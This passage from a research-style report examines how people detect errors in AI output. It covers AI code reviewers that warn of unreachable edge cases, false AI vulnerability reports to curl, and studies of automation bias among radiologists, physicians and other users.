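| Type checking | A value of the wrong kind, such as text in place of a number | A wrong value of the right kind |
| Independently written tests | Wrong results in the cases the tester chose, including misreadings by the model | Cases the tester didn't consider, and mistakes in the tests |
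| Proof | Any departure from the specification, for every permitted input | Whether the specification is right |

A type checker can confirm that the function that looks for close numbers returns True or False, but not that it returns the right one. An independent tester who thinks of trying [2.0, 2.0] will find the fault. A prover will find it only if the specification counts equal numbers as a pair.

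Proofs can also expose some mistakes in the specification itself. One Eiffel program in the debugging experiment represented a 24-hour clock. A precondition allowed users to set the hour to 24, but another rule limited it to 0 through 23, and the prover detected the conflict. If both rules had allowed 24, the prover would have found no conflict, and someone who knew how the clock should work would have had to notice the mistake.

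People who know what a program should do may not be able to read its code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of data analyses that a model had programmed. The researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for finding the most flaws. One analysis meant to explain sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most participants missed the omission even though noticing it required only basic marketing knowledge. The program ran without errors, so running it wouldn't have revealed the omission.

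## Invented edge cases in AI code review

Many teams now have a language model review each proposed change to their code, including changes that another model wrote. The model posts comments, and a programmer decides which ones to act on. Some comments warn of an invented edge case, which is an input that would break the code but can never reach it because another part of the program rules it out. A programmer who acts on such a comment adds code for a situation that can't occur, and that code can hide a real failure later.

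### True of the function, false of the program

Suppose a dashboard shows how quickly a server answers requests. One function calculates the mean of a list of response times. Another fetches the list and produces the text on the screen.

```
def mean_latency(latencies):
    return sum(latencies) / len(latencies)

def latency_panel(server, minute):
    latencies = fetch_latencies(server, minute)
    if not latencies:
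        return "No data"
    return f"{mean_latency(latencies):.0f} ms"
```

The expression `len(latencies)` is the number of items in the list, so the first function divides by zero and crashes if the list is empty. An AI reviewer comments on this and proposes that the function return 0 for an empty list.

The comment is true of mean_latency on its own, as running mean_latency([]) confirms. But the function's only caller, latency_panel, returns "No data" before the call if the list is empty. The caller therefore guarantees the non-empty list that mean_latency requires, so nobody using the dashboard can trigger the crash.

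The programmer accepts the proposal anyway:

```
def mean_latency(latencies):
    if not latencies:
        return 0
    return sum(latencies) / len(latencies)
```

The dashboard looks the same as before, and every test of it still passes. Months later, the monitoring system starts recording requests that time out as None, Python's marker for a missing value. Another programmer filters these out with a new line just below the check in latency_panel:

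```
    latencies = [x for x in latencies if x is not None]
```

Then the server goes down and every request times out. The fetched list is full of None values, so it passes the check, and the new line empties it. The added guard makes the dashboard show 0 ms, the best possible reading, so an alarm set to go off above 500 ms doesn't trigger. Without the guard, the panel would crash, and somebody would probably investigate.

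An empty list did eventually reach the function, which supports the AI reviewer's concern. Programs change and programmers forget preconditions, so there is a good case for protecting the function. But returning 0 is a bad way to protect it, because 0 is a false measurement. Stopping the program with the message "mean_latency needs at least one measurement" would guard against the same mistake and make the failure easier to diagnose.

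The same comment can also be right. Another panel on the dashboard shows the share of requests that failed. Web servers label each response with a status code, and codes of 500 and above mean the server failed.

```
def error_rate(statuses):
    return sum(s >= 500 for s in statuses) / len(statuses)

def error_panel(server, minute):
    return f"{error_rate(fetch_statuses(server, minute)):.1%}"
```

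No code here checks whether the list is empty, so the panel crashes whenever a server receives no requests for a minute. A review comment that an empty list will crash error_rate therefore identifies a real defect. Returning 0 would be a poor fix because "0.0%" suggests a healthy server, so the panel should show "No data" instead.

A programmer who reads only mean_latency and error_rate can't tell which comment is right, because the difference lies in their callers.

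### Why experts accept these comments

A single input that makes the program fail proves a defect. To refute a claimed defect, a programmer has to rule out every route by which such an input could arrive. The dashboard has only one route, but larger programs can have many. If a function has five callers and each of those has five callers of its own, there are up to 25 routes. At two minutes each, tracing all 25 would take 50 minutes, while accepting a two-line guard takes seconds.

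Expertise can make this worse. A programmer who knows Python sees at once that dividing by zero causes an error, so the comment passes a quick check. But that check confirms only that the function fails on zero, not that it could ever receive a zero. Running the function has the same limitation. In the assertions experiment, programmers often confirmed a suspected error by finding a failing example, but here such an example is easy to find and isn't enough to confirm the problem.

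The programmer may also not know the callers well, especially if a model wrote the code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that 40.1% of code changes written by AI agents were examined only by the developer who invoked the agent. That developer may never have read the surrounding code.

The proposed guard also looks harmless. Programmers learn early to handle empty input, so the advice matches good practice.

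Finally, rejecting a safety warning can feel riskier than accepting it. If a programmer dismisses the comment and the function later crashes, the written record shows that they ignored a warning. But few people will trace a false 0 ms reading on the dashboard a year later back to the decision to accept the comment.

### How to check a claimed edge case

A programmer can test a claim like this in four steps.

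1. **State the input.** For mean_latency, it is an empty list. A comment that the function "may fail on unexpected input" can't be checked until someone names the input.
2. **Find a path from a public entry point.** This is a place where users or other systems can reach the program, such as a web page or a command. A search for mean_latency finds one call, in latency_panel, which runs when someone opens the dashboard.
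3. **Look for the precondition along that path.** The check for an empty list comes before the call, and nothing between the two changes the list. After the later change, the check is still there but no longer guarantees anything, so the programmer has to read the lines in between.
4. **Write a test through that entry point.** The test should supply the input where it would enter the program, then look at what the user would see.

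For the latency panel, the test could look like this:

```
def test_latency_panel_without_requests(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(dashboard, "fetch_latencies", lambda server, minute: [])
    assert dashboard.latency_panel("web-1", "12:00") == "No data"
```

The second line temporarily replaces the function that fetches the data with one that returns an empty list. The original program passes this test, so the comment about mean_latency is wrong. An equivalent test of error_panel crashes, so the comment about error_rate is right.

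An AI reviewer that can run code might offer a test that calls mean_latency([]) directly as proof of a bug. The test would crash, but it skips the caller that prevents the problem, so the programmer should check whether the test starts from that caller or from the function itself.

The four steps can still give the wrong answer. The test above would keep passing after the later change, because an empty list from the data source still produces "No data". To expose the new fault, someone has to try a list that contains only None values. A search for the function's name can also miss callers, because some programs choose which function to call at runtime, and other teams may use the function in their own code. If the function belongs to a published library, it is itself a public entry point that anyone can call with any input, so the comment deserves more weight unless the documentation states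 the precondition.

A programmer short on time can ask the AI reviewer to list the calls that lead from a public entry point to the reported crash. The model may invent this path too, but checking one named path is much faster than searching for every possible path. Asking the model whether it is sure is less useful, because models can also withdraw correct answers when challenged.

If no path exists, the programmer can reject the comment and record the reason next to the function, for example "latency_panel guarantees a non-empty list". The next reviewer doesn't have to trace the callers again, and anyone who changes latency_panel is more likely to notice the precondition.

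### What developers' replies reveal

Developers often explain in public why they reject an AI reviewer's comment. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. People on the 341 open-source Python projects studied had marked 71% of the comments as resolved. The researchers then read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had replied to an unresolved comment.

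| Developer's reply | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment or fixed the problem | 114 |
| The code was intentional | 112 |
| The comment was factually wrong or a false positive | 63 |
| The code already handled the problem | 12 |
| The comment relied on something that didn't exist | 4 |
| Other, such as postponing the work or asking for discussion | 165 |
| Total | 470 |

The study has no separate category for invented edge cases. The closest match is the 12 replies saying that the code already handled the problem. In one, an agent had warned about an input, and the developer answered, "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case". More invented edge cases may be among the 63 wrong comments or the 112 about intentional code. In 64 of those 112, developers said the code suited project constraints that the agent couldn't see.

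Cynthia and colleagues classed only four comments as hallucinations, but they defined the term narrowly. One of the four was a warning that a change had removed build steps that never existed. The researchers put false claims about real code in the group of 63 instead. If a hallucination is any false content presented as fact, many more than four comments were hallucinations.

These replies can't show how often developers accept an invented edge case. A developer who accepts one adds the guard and marks the comment as resolved, and the study counts it as useful. If 1% of the 39,061 resolved comments were like this, the table would be missing about 390 invented edge cases. Developers can also mark a comment as resolved after dismissing it, so the 71% isn't an acceptance rate. The replies also don't represent all unresolved comments, since 93% of those received no reply.

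The study offers some support for the idea that developers are more likely to accept a comment when the fix is easy. They acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. But an agent may be more likely to supply code when the problem is clear, so the comments with code may simply have been better. Developers were also somewhat less likely to act on comments that justified themselves with a scenario or edge case than on those that cited a rule or an example, so they evidently don't accept every warning about what might go wrong. The paper gives conflicting dates for the pull requests, so it's unclear which versions of the tools wrote the comments.

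Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, instead asked developers at a large software company about their experience. They interviewed 24 people, then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026, though each person saw only some of the questions. Among those who answered the relevant questions:

- 35% said AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time.
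- 32% said the comments lacked unwritten knowledge of the project at least half the time, and 28% said the same of code or documentation outside the pull request.
- 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time.
- 89% had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant.

The mean_latency comment could easily have arisen from missing context if latency_panel was outside the pull request. The 89% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that developers checked every comment or traced any callers. Many could have looked only at the function itself. One interviewee described colleagues who introduced problems by applying comments that made sense "superficially".

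A survey can't measure how often this happens either, because people can't report mistakes they never noticed. Respondents were also positive about AI review overall, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their own reviews and 4% saying it had made them worse. Only 9% of those invited responded, and they may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

Researchers could measure how often developers accept invented edge cases by giving them the full program and a mix of reachable and unreachable cases, then counting how many of each they accept. This would give both a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

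### From critic models to current AI reviewers

The problem predates today's review tools. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described training a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They trained and tested it partly on bugs that contractors had inserted into the code and described as a reviewer would. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticism to human criticism in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

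But the critic invented bugs too, and the researchers warned that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they evidently rejected some of its false claims. When the researchers made the critic report more problems, both real and invented ones increased. The same trade-off applies to reviewers who lower their criterion and to automated filters that remove doubtful comments.

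Newer models may invent defects less often, at least when they can inspect the whole program. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. The researchers classed 35 patches as correct and 55 as plausible but wrong. The wrong patches had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix exposed a fault. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could read the codebase and run code.

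The reviewers rejected between 2 and 7 of the 35 correct patches, depending on the model and effort setting. In total, 27 of 315 reviews (9%) were false alarms. Only one of the 27 claimed a defect that doesn't occur.

| What the false alarm claimed | Reviews |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official repair also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside the reported issue | 5 |
| A real defect within the reported issue | 1 |
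| A defect that doesn't occur | 1 |
| Could not be verified | 2 |

Most of these disputes were about whether a real behaviour mattered. This fits the replies Cynthia and colleagues collected, in which developers said the code was intentional more often than they said the comment was wrong.

But one invented defect in 27 false alarms isn't a reliable estimate, partly because language models classified the claims and nobody checked the classifications. The count also leaves out any invented edge cases that a reviewer mentioned while approving a correct patch. And the researchers had instructed the reviewing models to reject patches only for unmet requirements or functional defects that matter, so a tool that comments on anything suspicious might invent more.

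Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI model to review code before it enters a project, so the company has an interest in the results. But the results aren't especially favorable to such tools. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, and Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting provides a strong safeguard.

False alarms also matter more in ordinary use than in this experiment. Of the models' 232 rejections, 205 (88%) were of wrong patches, but 61% of the patches in the experiment were wrong. The researchers calculate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. At that base rate, with the same pooled hit and false alarm rates, only about half of the rejections would be of wrong patches.

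A programmer who reads only the verdict can also miss a defect that the model found. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written feedback described the defect. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

### When a correct comment looks invented

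People can also mistake a true comment for an invented one. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Three AI tools, running models from 2026, reviewed past pull requests and raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised.

In another case from the paper, two of the tools commented that Java 25 was the latest long-term-support release, a version that gets updates for years. A human reviewer had confirmed that the file correctly named Java 21. Yang and colleagues say that both models fabricated the same version.

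But the models did not invent Java 25, which was released in September 2025 as a long-term-support version. If the pull request was older than that, the human reviewer was right at the time, and the models applied later knowledge to an earlier file. If it was newer, the models were right and the reviewer's information was out of date.

A benchmark that replays old pull requests should judge each claim by what was true when the code was written, while a developer at work should judge it by what is true today. Experts are particularly likely to flag a correct claim as false in fast-moving fields, where they may remember a fact that was correct a year ago but has since changed.

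### False vulnerability reports and curl

A claimed security hole takes more work to dismiss than an ordinary review comment, because ignoring a real one could expose users to attack. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over networks, have received many such claims from people using AI tools. The project used to pay a bug bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced.

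*Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, a summary of a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, lists AI-generated reports with vulnerabilities that didn't exist, made-up function names and false positives involving common functions such as strcpy. That function copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided, which can let an attacker overwrite memory, but the copy is safe if earlier code has limited the text's length. A report based only on the line with strcpy contains the same mistake as the comment about mean_latency. The reports were often long and elaborate, and maintainers had to check each one by hand.

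Even then, AI tools were finding real problems. In his *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg mentioned six reports from that week. Two were clearly "AI slop", his term for worthless model output, and one was a real problem. Researchers had used AI-powered tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was then preparing to announce.

The curl project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, though some slop still arrived, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026. Daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of his later posts, says that curl returned to HackerOne in March. The number of reports then doubled again, but their quality was now high, and maintainers confirmed about 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities.

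By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg called the quality "way higher than ever before" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Removing the payments may have discouraged careless reports, but the tools were improving at the same time, so curl's experience can't show how much either change contributed.

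Most of the reports still didn't describe vulnerabilities.

| Reports to curl | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Review by a Trail of Bits engineer, June 2026 | 22 | 1 at the time of writing |
| A set of AI findings, 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The April and June figures come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of 11 April and 12 June 2026. The June email describes a week-long review by an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models.

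A reported vulnerability that isn't confirmed may still be a real bug. Of the 45 findings in Stenberg (2026), five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. So 41 findings (91%) identified a real defect, though only 11% were vulnerabilities. Counting every unconfirmed vulnerability as a hallucination would put the error rate at 89% instead of 9%.

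The finding that was completely wrong shows why maintainers can't accept security advice just to be safe. Its proposed fix would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that had the vulnerability the report warned about.

Maintainers often have to do the same tracing as in the dashboard example to tell a bug from a vulnerability, because they need to work out whether an attacker could trigger the fault. Even Stenberg, who knows the code exceptionally well, can change his mind. On Friday 17 April he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was "just a bug", according to his *Daniel's week* email of 18 April 2026.

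The work has continued to grow. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The project had brought the release forward by a few weeks because one report revealed a particularly significant flaw. The 22 vulnerabilities show how much a project could lose by dismissing every report that looks machine-written, although they aren't a count of what AI found.

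## Whether experience improves detection

When Stenberg reads a vulnerability report, he draws on three kinds of experience. He has known curl's code for years, he has read many AI-generated reports, and he often learns later whether his first impression of a report was right. Most reviewers lack at least one of these. A surgeon may have twenty years of practice but only a month with a chatbot, while a student may use a chatbot every day but know little about the subject. Perhaps neither has ever practised finding errors and then learned which ones they missed.

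### Years in the field

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers one of the clearest comparisons between novices and veterans. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images used to guide next steps. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

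| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were about equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. Dratsch told RSNA, in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, that he had expected wrong suggestions to mislead less experienced readers but was surprised that they also misled the very experienced ones.

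A hospital could easily overlook the very experienced group's advantage if its system is rarely wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the figures imply an overall accuracy of about 71% for the very experienced group and 62% for the inexperienced group. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, overall accuracy would be about 82% and 79%, respectively.

The percentages come from different images, not from the same images with and without a suggestion. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the 12 images being harder to rate. The veterans may also have done better on those images because they are better at reading difficult mammograms, with or without advice.

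The groups were small and uneven. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, only 5 of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, averaging nearly 11 years of reading mammograms. The inexperienced group averaged 5 months and the moderately experienced group 13 months, so the experiment provides no evidence about radiologists with, say, five years of practice.

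Experience may help people act on a doubt as well as notice a problem. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that rated an image too high, and were less confident in their own ratings. Some may have seen that a suggestion looked wrong and deferred to it anyway.

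But knowledge can't help with something a reader barely looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which the share of cancers found by the median radiologist fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

The benefit of experience is less clear in programming. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience helped people judge assertions, and in the debugging experiment, experienced programmers did somewhat better without the model.

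### Medical experts and laypeople

A more direct test of domain knowledge gives experts and laypeople the same model output. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 without. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers to health questions and mark any hallucinated passages. For about three-quarters of the answers in the full collection, the researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to write something plausible but false, such as that cold air and dairy products cause pneumonia.

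Experts scored 0.70 on macro-F1, a 0-to-1 measure that gives equal weight to hallucinated and correct answers. Laypeople scored 0.57 and GPT-4 scored 0.56.

The paper also reports the average of the share of hallucinated answers that a group flagged and the share of correct answers that it passed. Someone who guessed would score about 50%.

| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
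|---|---|---|---|
| A medical website | 84% | 75% | 67% |
| Consumer questions about medicines | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Consumer questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 58% | 54% | 53% |

Experts did better with all three sources, and greater suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the first section's worked example, the original reviewer would score 75% on this measure, and only about 77% if they were not reluctant to flag statements.

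But the experts' advantage nearly disappeared on the questions sent to the National Library of Medicine. These averaged 42 words, compared with 7 or 8 for the others, and often included details of the person's situation. Experts judged 59% of the answers correctly, while someone who called every answer a hallucination would have been right about 71% of the time. The result is rough, because only about 60 of the 500 answers in the test were to these questions. It's still worrying, because the questions patients ask a chatbot are probably more like these.

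The experts said they had also looked things up, on sites such as UpToDate and the UK's National Health Service, so the comparison doesn't isolate what they already knew. Part of their advantage may have come from knowing where to check. All the participants knew they were looking for hallucinations, whereas a physician editing a letter may not be looking for them. The experts needed only an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, so they weren't necessarily practising specialists.

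Agarwal and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for the experts. The reported agreement between the experts' labels and the intended ones was almost perfect (0.83, where 1 is perfect). With this mix of answers, agreement that strong would require the experts to be right more than 90% of the time, but their reported accuracy was between 59% and 81%. The size of the gap between experts and laypeople is therefore uncertain.

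Even so, these results and the mammogram experiment suggest that domain knowledge improves detection. It gives only partial protection, and it may help least in the complicated cases where people most want an expert.

### What regular users look for

Frequent users of language models might learn to recognise hallucinations without knowing much about the subject. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure.

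About 60 respondents were unsure whether they had seen a hallucination or said they had seen none, but only about 35 used a model monthly or less often. So at least 20 people who used a model every week, and probably more, reported no definite encounter with a hallucination. Some may have used models only for tasks such as shortening their own text, where hallucinations are less common, but others had probably missed hallucinations.

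Of those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said the main sign was poor content, such as an answer that contradicted itself or was wrong. Another 5% relied on intuition or common sense. One participant said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct".

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students the same kind of question. In 46% of the useful comments, students described checking the model's answers. About 70% of those comments mentioned using another source, such as lecture slides or a test run of the code. The rest mentioned using the same model, for instance by asking the question again to see whether the answer changed.

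In the other 54% of comments, students described judging the answer directly. They were suspicious of answers that were illogical, unexpected, too long or too general, or that gave no sources. These signs can help users spot a poor answer, but a confident error may show none of them. For example, some wrong answers from CORA, the system that searches medical guidelines, came with convincing citations.

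Asking a model the same question again can expose a guess if the answer keeps changing, as it did with Kalai's birthday. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, as models often did with invented package names.

Both surveys rely on memory, so respondents could only describe how they recognised errors they had caught. People may also misreport their habits. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verified the model's output, but some of them also admitted they accepted its summaries without question.

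Frequent users may also learn to recognise the style of AI-written prose. Most people seem to be poor at this, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites research in which human raters did only slightly better than chance. But recognising AI prose is a different skill from detecting errors. A physician reviewing a model's draft already knows that a model wrote it and has to check whether the dose is right.

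### Using a model less and judging it better

When people see a model make mistakes, they use it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, 1, 3 or 5 of the attempts failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

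The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it would be worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. That value fell by 20 cents between the lowest and highest error rates, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the new prompts themselves, though, and doubts about their own prompts may have kept bids low even when they had seen the tool do well.

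They also had to bid before the tool drew anything, so the experiment measured how much they wanted to use the tool and couldn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong diagram.

Using a model less can reduce the number of errors a user accepts without making each accepted answer any more likely to be right. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong. A user who has lost trust in it asks only 50 of them, chosen at random, and accepts every answer. About 15 of those answers are wrong, so the error rate is still 30%. Another user asks all 100 questions and rejects 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Of the 70 answers this user accepts, 10 are wrong, or about 14%.

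Users could also reduce errors by learning which tasks a model does badly and doing those themselves. Anthis and colleagues expected people to be more put off by failures on simple diagrams than on complex ones, because failures on simple diagrams are more surprising. But the average bids in the two conditions differed by only about a cent, which could be due to chance.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

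People who know more about AI aren't necessarily better at judging how well they work with it. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per question.

Participants using AI answered about 13 questions correctly, 3 more than people who worked without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had answered about 17 correctly. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 452 people, which included its own group without AI and offered participants payment for judging their performance accurately.

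These results don't show that AI literacy makes people worse at finding errors. Someone can overestimate their total score and still doubt the answers that are wrong. The literacy scores also came from a self-rated questionnaire, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their logic too.

Self-ratings may not measure the relevant skill. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skill with generative AI didn't predict how they managed their use of a model in a science task or how well they did. Confidence is also too common to be much use in choosing reviewers. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

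People who do badly on a test normally overestimate their scores the most. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared when people used ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, suggests that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the finished work no longer reveals how much the person understands. If so, people who regularly produce good work with a model could become more confident without getting better at checking its output.

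The evidence on time spent with models is much weaker than the evidence on domain knowledge. It shows that users look for certain signs, respond to errors they see and tend to be overconfident, but not that frequent users catch more errors than occasional ones.

### When experience teaches

Psychologists who study expert judgement have long disagreed about whether to trust it. Daniel Kahneman belonged to a tradition that emphasised its biases, and Gary Klein to one that emphasised its successes. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable only when the situation provides reliable cues and people have the chance to learn those cues through practice and timely feedback.

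A nurse can learn to recognise when an infant is dangerously ill, because the same signs recur and the infant's condition soon shows whether the nurse was right. Experts making long-term political forecasts don't develop a similar skill, because the events are too unpredictable. They may still feel just as sure, because wrong intuitions feel the same as right ones.

Users get faster feedback on some model errors than on others. A programmer who accepts a call to a nonexistent function finds out when the program reaches that line, but an error in the price at which a discount starts may go unnoticed for months. A physician who signs a letter with the wrong dose may never find out, because another doctor sees the patient next.

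A reader who misses an error and never hears about it gets false confirmation, because the experience is the same as if the output had been correct. Kahneman and Klein give an extreme example of misleading feedback, an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

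Readers therefore learn mainly from the errors they catch, which tend to be the easier ones. Suppose a reader notices 90% of obvious errors, such as contradictions, and 10% of subtle ones, such as a plausible but wrong dose. The table shows the effect of a new model version that makes far fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
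| Obvious errors | 60 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 |
| Errors the reader notices | 58 | 13 |
| Errors the reader misses | 42 | 37 |

With the old version, 54 of the 58 errors that the reader notices are obvious, so the reader gets plenty of practice with contradictions and almost none with wrong doses. With the new version, the reader notices 78% fewer errors but misses only 12% fewer. The reader will probably conclude that the model has become far more reliable and may start to check less.

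New model versions can also make a reader's knowledge out of date. Someone who learned to distrust contradictory answers will have less use for that cue if the next model's wrong answers are consistent. A nurse who learns to recognize infection in infants doesn't face this problem, because the signs don't change every few months.

Relying on AI may also reduce practice in the underlying skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else could explain the drop, such as a change in the patients. Sánchez concludes that such studies don't establish how large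 or lasting the harm is. The AI marked growths on a screen, so language models could affect a specialist's knowledge quite differently.

Practice at finding errors would give readers feedback that ordinary use lacks, if someone pointed out the errors they missed. In visual search, feedback combined with periods when targets were frequent improved detection but also increased false alarms. Neither the mammogram experiment nor MedHalu tested whether people improve once they learn what they missed, so these studies of radiologists and medical experts don't show that such practice, or formal courses that provide it, would help.

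No published study appears to have followed the same users for months or years and regularly tested them on new errors of the same difficulty. Researchers would need such a study to find out whether ordinary use improves detection. If the difficulty varied, a change in the model could look like a change in the user.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a six-month pilot at a German university, comes closest to testing whether experience improves detection. It surveyed students and staff three times, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96% between the first and last surveys, but people joined and left along the way, so the rise doesn't describe a fixed group of users. The researchers recorded whether participants solved four mathematical problems correctly, but not whether they noticed when ChatGPT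 was wrong.

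## What training changes

Training for people who use language models ranges from a short video about hallucinations to hours of practice at finding them. Courses also teach different things, so they may help with different errors. The table applies four kinds of lesson to the discharge letter that says "methotrexate 10 mg daily", although patients take the drug weekly. The failure pattern in the third row is made up.

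| What people learn | Example | How it might help with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about models | Models produce false statements in confident wording | The reader becomes more suspicious of every line |
| Prompting | How to word a request | The model may make fewer errors or supply a source for the dose |
| Known failure patterns | This model often gets dosing intervals wrong | The reader checks "daily" before anything else |
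| Practice with feedback | Reviewing faulty letters, then seeing which errors got through | The reader gets into the habit of comparing the interval with the drug |

Teaching general facts about hallucination should mainly lower a reader's criterion, as a general warning does, so the reader flags more statements, both right and wrong. Teaching failure patterns and giving readers practice at finding errors are more likely to raise sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell errors from correct statements. Training in prompting can't help a reader who receives a finished draft, because prompting changes the text before anyone reviews it.

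### Physicians after a 20-hour course

Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references. One group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, calls these errors subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

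Three physicians then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They considered the accuracy of the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

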